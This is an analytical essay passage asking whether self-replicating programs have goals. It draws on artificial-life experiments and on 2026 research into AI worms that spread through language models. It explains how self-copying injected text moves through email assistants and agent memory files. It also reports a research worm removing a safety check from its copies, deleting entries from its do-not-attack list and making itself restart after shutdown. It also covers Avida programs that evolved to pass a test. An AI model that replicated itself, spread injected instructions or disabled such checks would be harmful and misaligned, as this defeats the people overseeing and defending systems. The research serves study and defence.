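The example of blinking shows only that a fixed reaction can have a function, as the domain list and the one-in-seven rule did. We say that blinking is for protecting the eyes, but we don't usually say that the eyelid wants them protected. The person does, and shows it by putting on goggles when blinking isn't enough.

The claim about situations that never come up is false of malware, because it is defenders' job to create such situations. In all three cases, the program kept following its rule in conditions its author had not allowed for. Morris's worm kept adding copies to machines that were already failing, and Conficker kept connecting to the people trying to remove it. Mirai could do nothing when an owner restarted a camera and changed the password.

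The objection has some force against the MacDermott measure. A script that always takes the one useful action gets a perfect score, and so does a program that looks up the right action for each of two kinds of machine. The measure depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish a table of ready-made responses from a program that works out what to do. A program with a table long enough to cover every defence would score perfectly and be as hard to remove as one that could plan. Dennett's account would give little reason to deny that it had a goal, but it wouldn't have one on the account that requires a represented objective. Dennett points out how quickly such tables grow, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write one, and none of these three programs came close to covering every defence.

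Calling Conficker's rules a goal would mislead someone planning to remove the worm, because any new response would come from its programmers. While they were active, defenders had to prepare for whatever they might think of next. After the programmers stopped making changes, the worm kept generating its lists of domain names by the same method, so defenders could work out the names in advance.

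## Tierra and Avida: programs selected for copying themselves

Programmers wrote the survival rules of the Morris worm, Conficker and Mirai, so their intentions could explain those rules. Researchers have also built systems, such as Tierra and Avida, in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors, compete for memory and running time, and end up doing things that nobody wrote or wanted. If selection can give a program a goal that no programmer gave it, we might expect to see it in these systems.

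### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose machine language has only 32 instructions. Its memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Ray began each run by placing a single hand-written program in it, an 80-instruction "ancestor" that did nothing except copy itself. The ancestor searched for the marker patterns at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a free block of that length and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program.

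Tierra is designed to make errors. It generally flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3 to 8 percent of the ancestor's copies would contain an error. It also flips bits throughout memory at a lower rate. When memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper begins removing programs, oldest first, though programs whose instructions keep failing move up the queue. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that without the reaper the creatures "would live forever" and leave no room for new ones. Programs that leave more copies before the reaper reaches them become more common, without anything in Tierra scoring them.

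Within the first few million instructions of a run, shorter programs that could not copy themselves alone usually appeared. Ray traced how flipping one bit in the ancestor could produce one of them, 45 instructions long. The flip turns the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program therefore calculates its length as 45 and copies only that many instructions, which leaves out the copying routine.

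On most computers the short program would be useless, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code and prevents them only from writing to each other's memory. The short program has no copying routine, so its search for one continues into neighbouring memory. If a complete program is close enough, the short one runs that program's routine to copy itself. It has 45 instructions to copy, compared with its host's 80, so each copy takes less time. Ray called such programs parasites, although they harmed their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, and the reaper removed them.

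Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites. When Ray placed the 45-instruction parasite between two copies of a resistant program, the parasite multiplied a little before dying out. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could coexist with the same program, but the 14 other variants of that length that Ray tested could not. The variant that succeeded happened to have a way round the resistance already.

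Later programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites in turn, and the parasites died out. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the address and length stored there with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's running time went into copying the hyper-parasite.

### Avida and the test environment

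Avida works much like Tierra but adds rewards. A program that performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives gets more running time, and so copies itself faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One account concerns Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, who was studying how programs come to withstand high mutation rates. Faster copying would have confused his results, so he tried to prevent it. He set Avida to pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a separate test environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

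Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that he was supplying the same input numbers in every test. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those numbers.

Suppose a mutation makes a program stop copying when it receives the numbers used in Ofria's test. In the normal environment, where inputs vary at random, the program still copies almost as fast as before. It also passes the test, because Avida deletes only mutants that copy faster than their parents during the test. Descendants that keep the mutation score zero, as their parents did, so they pass however fast they copy in the normal environment. Ten later improvements of 10 percent each would make the line 2.6 times as fast, and every one would pass. The mutations may have come in a different order, but each would have had to pass the same test.

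Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose because programs now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time, at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by eliminating the separate test, in which programs could behave differently. He instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent while the programs ran, and removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

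Lehman and colleagues describe the programs as "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator. To do this, the programs only had to respond to particular numbers. A worker who slows down only while an inspector is present behaves in the same way, but the worker knows that the inspector is there and wants to hide something. If Ofria had supplied those numbers in the normal environment, the programs would presumably have stopped copying there too, and so left fewer offspring, even though there was no test to pass. The programs that relied on chance were even less like a deceitful worker, because they passed the test without distinguishing it from anything else.

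One could reply that the response did represent the test. On theories of representation like Millikan's, what a signal stands for depends on the link that made responding to it useful. Responding to the numbers was useful because they were linked to the test, so on this view the numbers stood for the test. That seems reasonable for the numbers, but it falls well short of deceit, because nothing in the program stood for Ofria, what he might conclude, or the deletion that would follow.

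### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a replicator that somebody wrote, so one could argue that copying was the programmer's aim all along and that selection only found better ways to achieve it. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a hand-written replicator.

The experiment starts with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The bytes are run as code in BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. In each round, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program for a limited number of steps and splits it again. A running program can overwrite both itself and its partner. The system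 doesn't reward programs for copying or for anything else.

To detect a takeover by replicators without inspecting every program, the researchers used a measure they call high-order entropy:

$$C = H - \frac{K}{n}$$

Here *H* is the Shannon entropy of the soup in bits per byte, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the whole soup, estimated with a file compressor, and *n* is the number of bytes. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 and cannot be compressed, so *K*/*n* is also 8 and *C* is 0. If copies of one program made of 64 different bytes fill the soup, the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6, but the description is so short that *K*/*n* is near 0 and *C* is close to 6. A sudden rise in *C* therefore suggests that something has been copying itself.

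Replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Turning off the small rate of random mutation in the default settings made little difference. Replicators present by chance at the start couldn't explain the result either. Three of 1,000 runs that lasted only 128 rounds ended in a takeover, compared with 22 percent of such runs when the researchers planted one working replicator in each soup. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

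The researchers found replicators in other languages too, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. There, replicators that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory usually replaced earlier ones that copied themselves differently. No replicator ever appeared in SUBLEQ, an even more minimal language, where the shortest one they could write by hand took 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a replicator of 25 bytes, but none appeared by itself there either.

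A follow-up from the same Google team challenges part of this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, takes the resulting copy, and repeats this through five generations on several separate tapes. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes come out consistently, the program counts as a replicator. The detector let them measure how long the first replicator takes to appear, whether or not it later takes over.

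| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs and rewriting each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies found shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

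The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long. If the reading and writing positions start 64 bytes apart, they point to corresponding places in the two programs, so copying needs no further alignment.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that random mutation finds replicators at least as easily as interaction does, provided that the mutations come from a suitable distribution. When they mutated between one byte in 200 and one in 50, with all values equally likely, mutation needed 40 to 190 times as many programs as interaction to find a replicator. With the best distribution in the table, it needed fewer than interaction did. So the 2024 paper was right that interaction beats untuned mutation, but interaction isn't an especially powerful way to search. This fits an older observation by the computer scientist John Koza, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025)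 mentions, that random search can find self-replicating programs in Lisp.

Mutation cannot make a replicator spread, though, because it changes each program separately. Knierim and colleagues also blocked many of the copying steps that join strings of bytes in new combinations. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

If we define a program's function by its history, it matters whether replicators have only just appeared or have already spread. The first replicator in a soup copies itself by accident. No earlier copies explain why it is there, so copying is not its selected function. A few hundred rounds later, the soup may contain thousands of its descendants. Copying is their selected function, since they are there because their ancestors copied themselves while other programs did not. Yet a descendant may match the first replicator byte for byte and do exactly the same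 things, so this difference in function doesn't help us predict what either program will do next.

### Is copying these programs' goal?

The Avida programs are probably the best case for saying that self-replicating programs can have a goal of surviving. Ofria did not write their response to the test inputs, and it defeated what he was trying to do, so we cannot trace its purpose to him. The only good explanation for why the response became so common is that programs with it left more copies, which is what Millikan's and Neander's accounts require of a function. Their accounts also explain why a Tierra parasite with no host nearby seems to be failing at something.

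Selection in these systems favours copying, and survival matters only as far as it leads to more copies. After the soup filled, Tierra's programs at first generally reproduced only once before the reaper removed them. A program that lasted forever without copying itself would have had no descendants to inherit its durability. So these programs have the function of surviving only in a secondary sense, if at all, and when lasting and copying conflict, selection favours the programs that leave more copies.

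If having a goal requires representing an objective, these programs have no goals. Tierra's ancestor program calculates its own location and length, a minimal kind of self-representation, and uses both to copy itself. But nothing in it represents there being more copies or its own survival. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that Tierra's programs "have no goals", though in context this may mean only that Ray set the programs no task. Individual programs also don't change their methods after a failure. The 45-instruction parasite kept doing the same thing among resistant neighbours until it died out.

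The Avida population is a harder case because it did change its means. When Ofria blocked one route, the population evolved another, which looks a lot like Bennett's "somehow". Abel and colleagues would point out that we don't have to treat the single program as the candidate agent, so perhaps the population has the goal.

Two of Ray's long runs suggest that populations of self-copying programs do not aim at their own survival. The programs had grown to about ten times their original length while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. A program of 1,000 instructions would pick up between 0.4 and 1 errors per copy on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the ancestor. Eventually hardly any program could produce a working copy, and both populations died out. Ray suggests that the genomes "may simply have 'melted'". A population that aimed to survive would have had every reason to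 stop its programs from getting longer. Selection instead favoured programs that copied themselves better than their neighbours at the time, whatever the later effect on the population. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in which programs could evolve their own mutation rates. Selection reduced the rates to zero, which helped in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but left the programs unable to adapt later.

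So selection gave these programs functions that no programmer had intended, but the evidence that it gave them goals is poor. These programs are fairly simple, though, and selection also produced animals, which do want things. Another example from Lehman and colleagues hints at how goals might begin to evolve. Researchers rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it, but gave them no way to sense where it ended. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. The stored count stands for distance and controls when the organism stops, so it is closer to a representation than anything in a Tierra parasite, but it doesn't represent an outcome that the organism is trying to bring about.

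### Does malware evolve?

Ray wrote in 1991 that computer viruses and worms are capable of replication "but fortunately, not evolution". His reason was that almost any random change breaks real machine code. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes, and he ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on real computers might be difficult to eradicate. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami make the same comparison in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011). In artificial-life languages, between several percent and tens of percent of mutations leave a working program, while ordinary PC machine code tolerates far fewer.

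Many malware writers include a routine that changes how the code looks each time it copies itself, so that scanners searching for known byte sequences miss it. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and contrast it with functional variation, which changes what the program does. Cryptic variants all behave alike, so a defence that detects that behaviour stops all of them.

Their further claim that without functional variation the copies cannot differ in reproductive success seems too strong, because a scanner may recognise some disguises and miss others, and then some copies will outlast the rest. The better reason for denying that this is evolution is that the advantage usually isn't inherited. Suppose a scanner recognises 90 percent of the disguises that a routine can produce, and removes 900 of 1,000 copies. If the remaining 100 make ten copies each, and the routine gives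 every copy a fresh disguise, the scanner removes about 900 again, and so on in every later generation. If the copies had inherited their parents' disguises, nearly all 1,000 would have escaped. The copies do inherit the routine itself, but it is the same in all of them.

Ray's statement needs an exception for accidents. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a damaged copy of the CIH virus that could still replicate and that most scanners no longer recognised. An error in Microsoft Word also corrupted macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language inside documents. This produced thousands of variants, some of which could still spread. Changes like these passed to later copies and could affect which ones survived, so they count as evolution on a very small scale. But the paper describes no case of useful accidents building on one another, as they did repeatedly in Tierra. As far as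 Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had engineered all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs of 2007. They thought malware that evolves new functions was feasible but had not yet appeared, though their evidence is too old to rule it out today.

Malware as a whole has still changed enormously. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares its history to one community of species replacing another, as when shrubs take over a field and trees later replace the shrubs. The comparison is apt because succession doesn't require any plant to become a different species. Similarly, new malware can displace old malware without any program changing itself, because people keep writing new programs.

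Malware authors select features much as a horse breeder selects horses. When an author keeps the features that got past last year's scanners, those features have a history of selection as well as a place in the author's plans. But the malware stops improving when its author stops working on it, as happened with Conficker.

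## Self-replicating prompts and agents stored as text files

One of Tierra's parasites had no copying routine of its own and multiplied by running its neighbour's. Text can spread in a similar way through a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The model reads the text, follows its instructions and writes it out again. The text that spreads is then separate from the model that reasons, and different people often control them, which makes it harder to say where any goal would be.

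### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm of this kind in a laboratory and named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. It targeted email assistants that use a language model to draft messages. Many of these assistants store past emails in a database. When the user wants a draft, the assistant finds the stored emails most similar to the current message and gives them to the model as background. The model receives the old emails and the user's request as one stretch of text, so it can treat a sentence in an old email as an instruction.

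The worm is an email containing text designed to make the model treat it as instructions. The instructions are to repeat the text in the model's answer and to carry out a further task, such as listing private details from other emails. When the email arrives, the assistant only stores it. Later, when the user writes to someone else, the search retrieves the stored email and the model includes the text in its draft. Once the user sends that draft, the recipient's assistant stores the text too. The researchers call this "zero-click" because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the text automatically.

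The first tests used 50 emails from one researcher's account and an email program the team had written. For the text to spread, the search had to find it and the model had to repeat it. Giving the model more emails made the search more likely to find the text but the model less likely to repeat it, as the results for Google's Gemini Pro show.

| Emails given to the model | Search finds the text | Model repeats it and does the task | Text reaches a new assistant |
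|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

The worm did best when the number was in the middle of the range, but the assistant's developer chooses that number, and the worm had no influence over it.

For a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used a newer Gemini model and 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant wrote replies or expanded drafts with 20 emails as background, the text reached a new assistant about once in five emails. They also passed the text along chains of 20 mailboxes, assuming each time that the search had found it. Up to the eleventh mailbox, more than 90 percent of attempts still produced an exact copy and completed the task. By the twentieth, between 40 and 80 percent did, depending on how many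 emails the model received. At the end of the chain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the text nearly every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro copied it 64 percent of the time.

Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), the conference version, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected client compromised 20 more within one to three days. All of this happened in laboratories, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes the work as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one was observed on public email systems. A user who read the draft before sending it would also see the list of private details at the bottom. Few others have since built on the idea. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 attacks that work through prompts and counts only three worms among them, including AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

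Cohen and colleagues also built a defence that doesn't depend on whether the worm has a goal. Text that spreads this way has to appear in both the model's input and its output, so the defence compares the two and warns the user if they are too similar. In the main test, it caught every copy and raised a false alarm on about one in 66 ordinary emails. It was less reliable on a different collection of emails, and the team didn't test it against attackers who knew how it worked.

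### Text that stays in an agent's files

A defence that compares wording will probably work poorly if the wording changes from copy to copy. This is likely among AI agents, which often summarise or reword what they pass on. An agent here is a language model plus its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used language models to produce texts meant to keep working after being summarised, paraphrased or shortened. The exact words were often lost, but the instructions to store the text and pass it on survived more often than they did in texts not prepared this way.

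Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. Agents in these frameworks keep notes, task lists and memories in files, and the harness regularly feeds some of those files back to the model. An automated analysis of the source code found 31 places where stored text could reach the model this way. The test began with a single message from an ordinary account, and nobody had to do anything after that. An agent saved the text in one of its files, read it again later and posted it to a shared channel, where another agent picked it up. The text spread along a chain of three agents in each framework, and along another chain that crossed between frameworks. In separate tests, an agent with few permissions passed instructions to an agent that could run code, and the second agent carried them out. An infected agent also sent out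 private files from its workspace.

Zha and Wang tested two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both complied every time. They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how developers build agents, not in any particular model. Two small models, both outdated by 2026, are weak evidence for that, and Zha and Wang leave their more detailed measurements to a later version of the paper. The Morris II results also suggest that the model can matter a good deal.

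Another of Zha and Wang's experiments comes close to testing whether a system looks for a new route when its usual one is blocked. In one framework, they switched off some of the agents' permissions. Agents that couldn't send messages kept the text in their files but didn't spread it, and agents that couldn't write files spread it but didn't keep it. Agents with neither permission didn't keep or spread the text, but they also couldn't do their normal work. An agent with the goal of spreading the text might have looked for another way to do it, and the paper reports no agent that did. This is only weak evidence that the agents lacked that goal, because there may have been no other way, and Zha and Wang were testing access controls rather than looking for workarounds.

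Their defence marks text from untrusted sources, along with anything a model writes after reading it. It bars an agent from rereading marked files while the agent can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. This stopped all of their attacks in the framework where they tested it. They also prove that the defence blocks every worm of this type if the harness supervises every relevant read and action, but that condition is hard to meet in real software.

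### Agents small enough to copy

In these experiments, an agent carried someone else's text alongside its own. Copying a whole agent may not be much harder. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that attracted intense interest in early 2026, defines each agent by a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the framework, and a language model, typically reached over the internet, does the reasoning.

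Discussions of AI systems copying themselves have mostly been about a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the agent's text files. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the weights would take more than nine days to send, while the text files would take about 0.04 seconds.

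This difference is the starting point of a 2026 argument about "personality self-replicators", agents that copy their defining files to another computer and run the copy. Suppose Alice sets up an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a server at a cloud hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent the server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the new agent. The two BobClaws now have the same personality and "quasi-goals".

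The prefix "quasi-" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the desire, whether or not it really does. Dennett uses the same standard, but he also claims that a system needs nothing more to really have the desire.

The example is harmless because Alice asked for the copy and can delete it. Agents that nobody supervises any longer are more worrying, because they might run scams to pay for their servers. Hosting companies could shut down the servers, model providers could refuse the agents' requests, and financial firms could cut off their money. But an agent can switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model that anyone can run, and cryptocurrency may be hard to block. Even so, on this argument the threat is probably not existential, because these agents are like computer viruses, which cause a great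 deal of expense and trouble without endangering civilisation. A model that could steal and run its own weights would be more dangerous, partly because it would have to be far more capable.

According to the argument, two kinds of optimisation would occur together. Each agent would pursue goals and look for ways round obstacles, and agents that left more copies would become more common. An agent can also add to its own files, so copies can come to differ and pass on their differences.

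The first kind is wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates with a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, regardless of what was going on inside it. This sense of wanting is very close to Bennett's "somehow".

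Suppose that 100 agents are running and one has an instruction in its files to start a new copy every month so that it won't be lost. If every copy keeps the instruction and nobody shuts any agent down, after seven months there will be 128 agents with it and still only 99 without it, even though no agent has changed its aims. Selection worked the same way in Tierra, but only on short strings of machine instructions. Here it works on a sentence that describes an outcome, which a model that can plan reads when deciding what to do. Selection among text files could therefore spread a represented objective. Natural language also tolerates small changes much better than ordinary machine code does, so Ray's reason for thinking that computer viruses wouldn't evolve barely applies here.

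None of this had been shown to happen when the argument appeared. Researchers had tested some of the separate skills involved, but the argument included no case of an agent that had spread without a person's help. It also included no measurements of how often agents try to copy themselves unasked or how long a copy could support itself. One project that advertised hosting beyond any human's control looked like a scam. Stories about OpenClaw agents were hard to check because people could have written the agents' posts themselves or prompted the agents to write them.

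### Who has the goal?

A chain letter's writer promises good luck to people who copy it and misfortune to people who don't. The letter may keep circulating long after the writer has forgotten it, yet nobody thinks the letter itself wants anything. Copying it is an instrumental goal for its readers, who want good luck or at least to avoid bad luck. If copying it offered readers nothing they wanted, the letter would soon stop spreading.

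Like the letter, the text in Morris II has no goal of its own. How well the same text spread depended on whether Claude or Gemini read it. The model on its own is no better a candidate for having a goal of spreading, because without the text it writes ordinary emails, and it may be serving huge numbers of other users with quite different aims.

The comparison is weaker when applied to the reader. Somebody who copies a chain letter has a reason to, and could decide that the luck isn't worth the postage. We have no evidence that the email model wanted anything that copying the text would bring about. It seems to have followed the instruction much as it would have followed one from its user, who only wanted to answer an email.

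The person who wrote the text certainly does have a goal, though in Morris II it is a rather limited one. The attacker has no role after the first email, and the private details go to the victims' correspondents, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the purpose of stealing data in this way as embarrassing people. Arresting the attacker would not affect the copies already in people's mailboxes.

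| Case | What spreads | What reasons | Who wanted it to spread | Is there evidence of a new route after a block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain letter | The letter | Its readers | The first writer, and readers for their own reasons | Readers could easily find one |
| Morris II | Text in emails | The model behind each assistant | The attacker | None, and the model only writes drafts |
| Zha and Wang's worm | Instructions in agents' files | The model behind each agent | The attacker | None in one limited test |
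| BobClaw | The agent's own files | The model it calls | Alice | None, since the case is imaginary |

### Is the running combination the right unit?

One could object that splitting up the system like this guarantees that we won't find a goal in any part of it. A person can want something even though no single neuron does. On this view, we should ask whether the text, model and harness running together have a goal. Chalmers takes a similar position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it.

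For an agent like BobClaw, this seems right. The files supply its instructions and history, the model does the reasoning, and the harness lets it act and see the results. If a hosting company closed BobClaw's server and BobClaw opened an account somewhere else, only the three parts together would have done that, and a defender would have to outwit the combination.

It helps much less with Morris II, where the combination lasts only while it writes one email. It can't check whether the text arrived, and it can't try again. It does contain a written instruction that the model consults, so it is closer to having a represented objective than Conficker was. But the instruction describes an action (repeating some text) rather than an outcome (being in more mailboxes). The model would presumably repeat the text just as faithfully in a draft that nobody would send.

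Zha and Wang's infected agents fall somewhere in between. They keep running, have tools, and encounter the text repeatedly, so they could pursue an outcome if the text described one. An experiment could fairly easily test whether they would persist after a failure by blocking the first route to the outcome and leaving a second open.

Another objection is that the term "quasi-desire" covers too much to be useful. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real desires. He is right that the term doesn't separate the two, but Chalmers introduced it to set aside the question of which desires are real.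 In practice, we can separate them by blocking one route to a goal and seeing whether the system finds another. ELIZA turned people's statements into questions by fixed rules, so if someone refused to answer, it had no other way to find out about them.

Treating the combination as the unit also makes survival harder to define. If Alice deletes the first BobClaw, the copy carries on with the same files, and it isn't clear whether BobClaw has survived. If the agent moves to a different model, its instructions go with it, but the new model may follow them more or less faithfully than the old one did. In all these cases, the agent depends on a model that somebody else usually runs, unlike the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses a locally hosted model. A provider that cuts off an agent like BobClaw stops it for the moment, but anyone who still has the 50 kilobytes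 of text can restart it with another model.

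## Worms that plan with a language model

If a worm carries its own language model, or installs one on the machines it infects, no provider can cut off its access to the model. Two research teams built systems of this kind in 2026. Both systems devised some of their methods while running, which older worms could not do because they followed fixed rules.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built one of these worms for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm combines a harness with an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, which they don't name. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip language models need to run at a useful speed.

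The team released the worm on an isolated imitation of a company network, with 33 virtual machines representing servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. Every machine had at least one weakness, such as outdated software or a default password, and could reach every other machine. The team installed no antivirus or other active defences. Real networks are harder because a worm would have to find the weak machines among well-maintained ones, and someone might be monitoring the network.

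The worm's overall aim was to take over as many machines as possible without human help. The harness divided this into stages and gave the model a narrower goal at each one, such as getting into a particular machine or starting a working copy of the worm there. The team withheld the exact wording because it might help an attacker. They did not tell the worm to hide, to make itself hard to remove or to change its own code.

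They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting from a single copy. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper says that it took over 73.8 percent of the network, but that seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses. As a share of the 33 machines, it is 70 percent.)

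Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method, but made a mistake in carrying it out. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy. If attempts were independent, at least one in three would succeed 82 percent of the time, but some machines were much harder than others, so the real benefit of retrying was smaller. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

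Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The harness supplied published information about these flaws, and the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm was therefore not limited to methods the model had learned in training.

A camera or an old office computer can't run a language model of this size. In the worm's design, a copy on such a device sends its requests to an infected machine that has a GPU, and if that machine fails, another takes over. The main runs didn't test this part because the team had too few GPUs to put real ones in all 15 networks. Instead, it used a shared pool outside the networks for all the reasoning. Each copy sent its requests back through the chain of infected machines to the first one, so cutting off that machine would presumably have stopped every copy from planning.

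In a separate test, the team gave the worm administrator access to the five machines that were meant to have GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm set up the language model on the machine and started a copy of itself that used that model. A worm could therefore plausibly keep running its own model on the machines it takes over, but the whole cycle never occurred in a single main run.

Some of the best evidence about goals comes from unplanned incidents. On some machines, new copies stopped immediately because a safety check wrongly classified them as outside the test environment. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the new copy's code, removed it and started the copy successfully. The worm's files also contained a list of machines it must not attack, and it sometimes found this list and deleted the entry for its next target. A barrier outside the virtual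 machines, which the worm couldn't reach, still contained it.

In two runs, the worm also set a copy to restart automatically if anyone stopped it. In another run, which the researchers left out of the averages, they accidentally included the network's administrator passwords in the worm's files. The copies shared the passwords and spread very quickly. The researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, and it spread across the network again.

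These are anecdotes, and we don't know how many similar obstacles stopped the worm. But they describe behaviour that nobody had programmed into it.

### Copying the model as well

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server and install a complete language model there, along with a harness to run it. The researchers instructed the agent to do this. In the prompt, they named the server, asked for the server's login details and a working copy of the model, and told the agent not to stop until it had finished or, in some versions, had started a second agent to do the copying.

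The team made the targets easy. Each was a web application built for the test, with one simple flaw and no defences. Exploiting the flaw revealed the login details for the whole machine. The agents still had to find the flaw themselves and decide how to move and set up the model.

The Qwen models in the table are open-weight, so they could copy themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their Claude and GPT models private, so those models couldn't copy themselves and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from files that the team had placed on the starting machine.

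| Model giving the commands | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
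| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Palisade excludes refusals from the rates it reports. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, because an attacker could reword the request until the model complied. The rates are less useful for predicting how well an unattended worm would spread, because a copy stops spreading if its model refuses.

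Breaking in was usually easier than installing the model. GPT-5 gained full control of the server in 45 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, but it never produced a working copy. The success rate rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without help after the initial prompt. The prompt included an instruction to pass it on, so each new copy received the same text. Morris II also used a self-copying prompt, but here the prompt travels with a model that can process it.

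That chain is possible, but we can't tell from it how often it would happen. Palisade tested three successive stages separately with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the success rates without refusals were 19, 9 and 6 percent. If those rates applied independently to one chain, it would complete all three stages about once in a thousand tries.

Palisade measured whether agents can replicate, and says that whether they tend to is a separate question. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best at the task, but it never installed a copy of Claude, so its 29 successes are no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself. They do show that a model can complete a long and difficult copying task just because it was told to.

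### An aim that exists as text

In these worms, the harness repeatedly prompts the model with the desired outcome, such as a working copy on another machine. Unlike the text in Morris II, these instructions describe a result and leave much of the method to the model.

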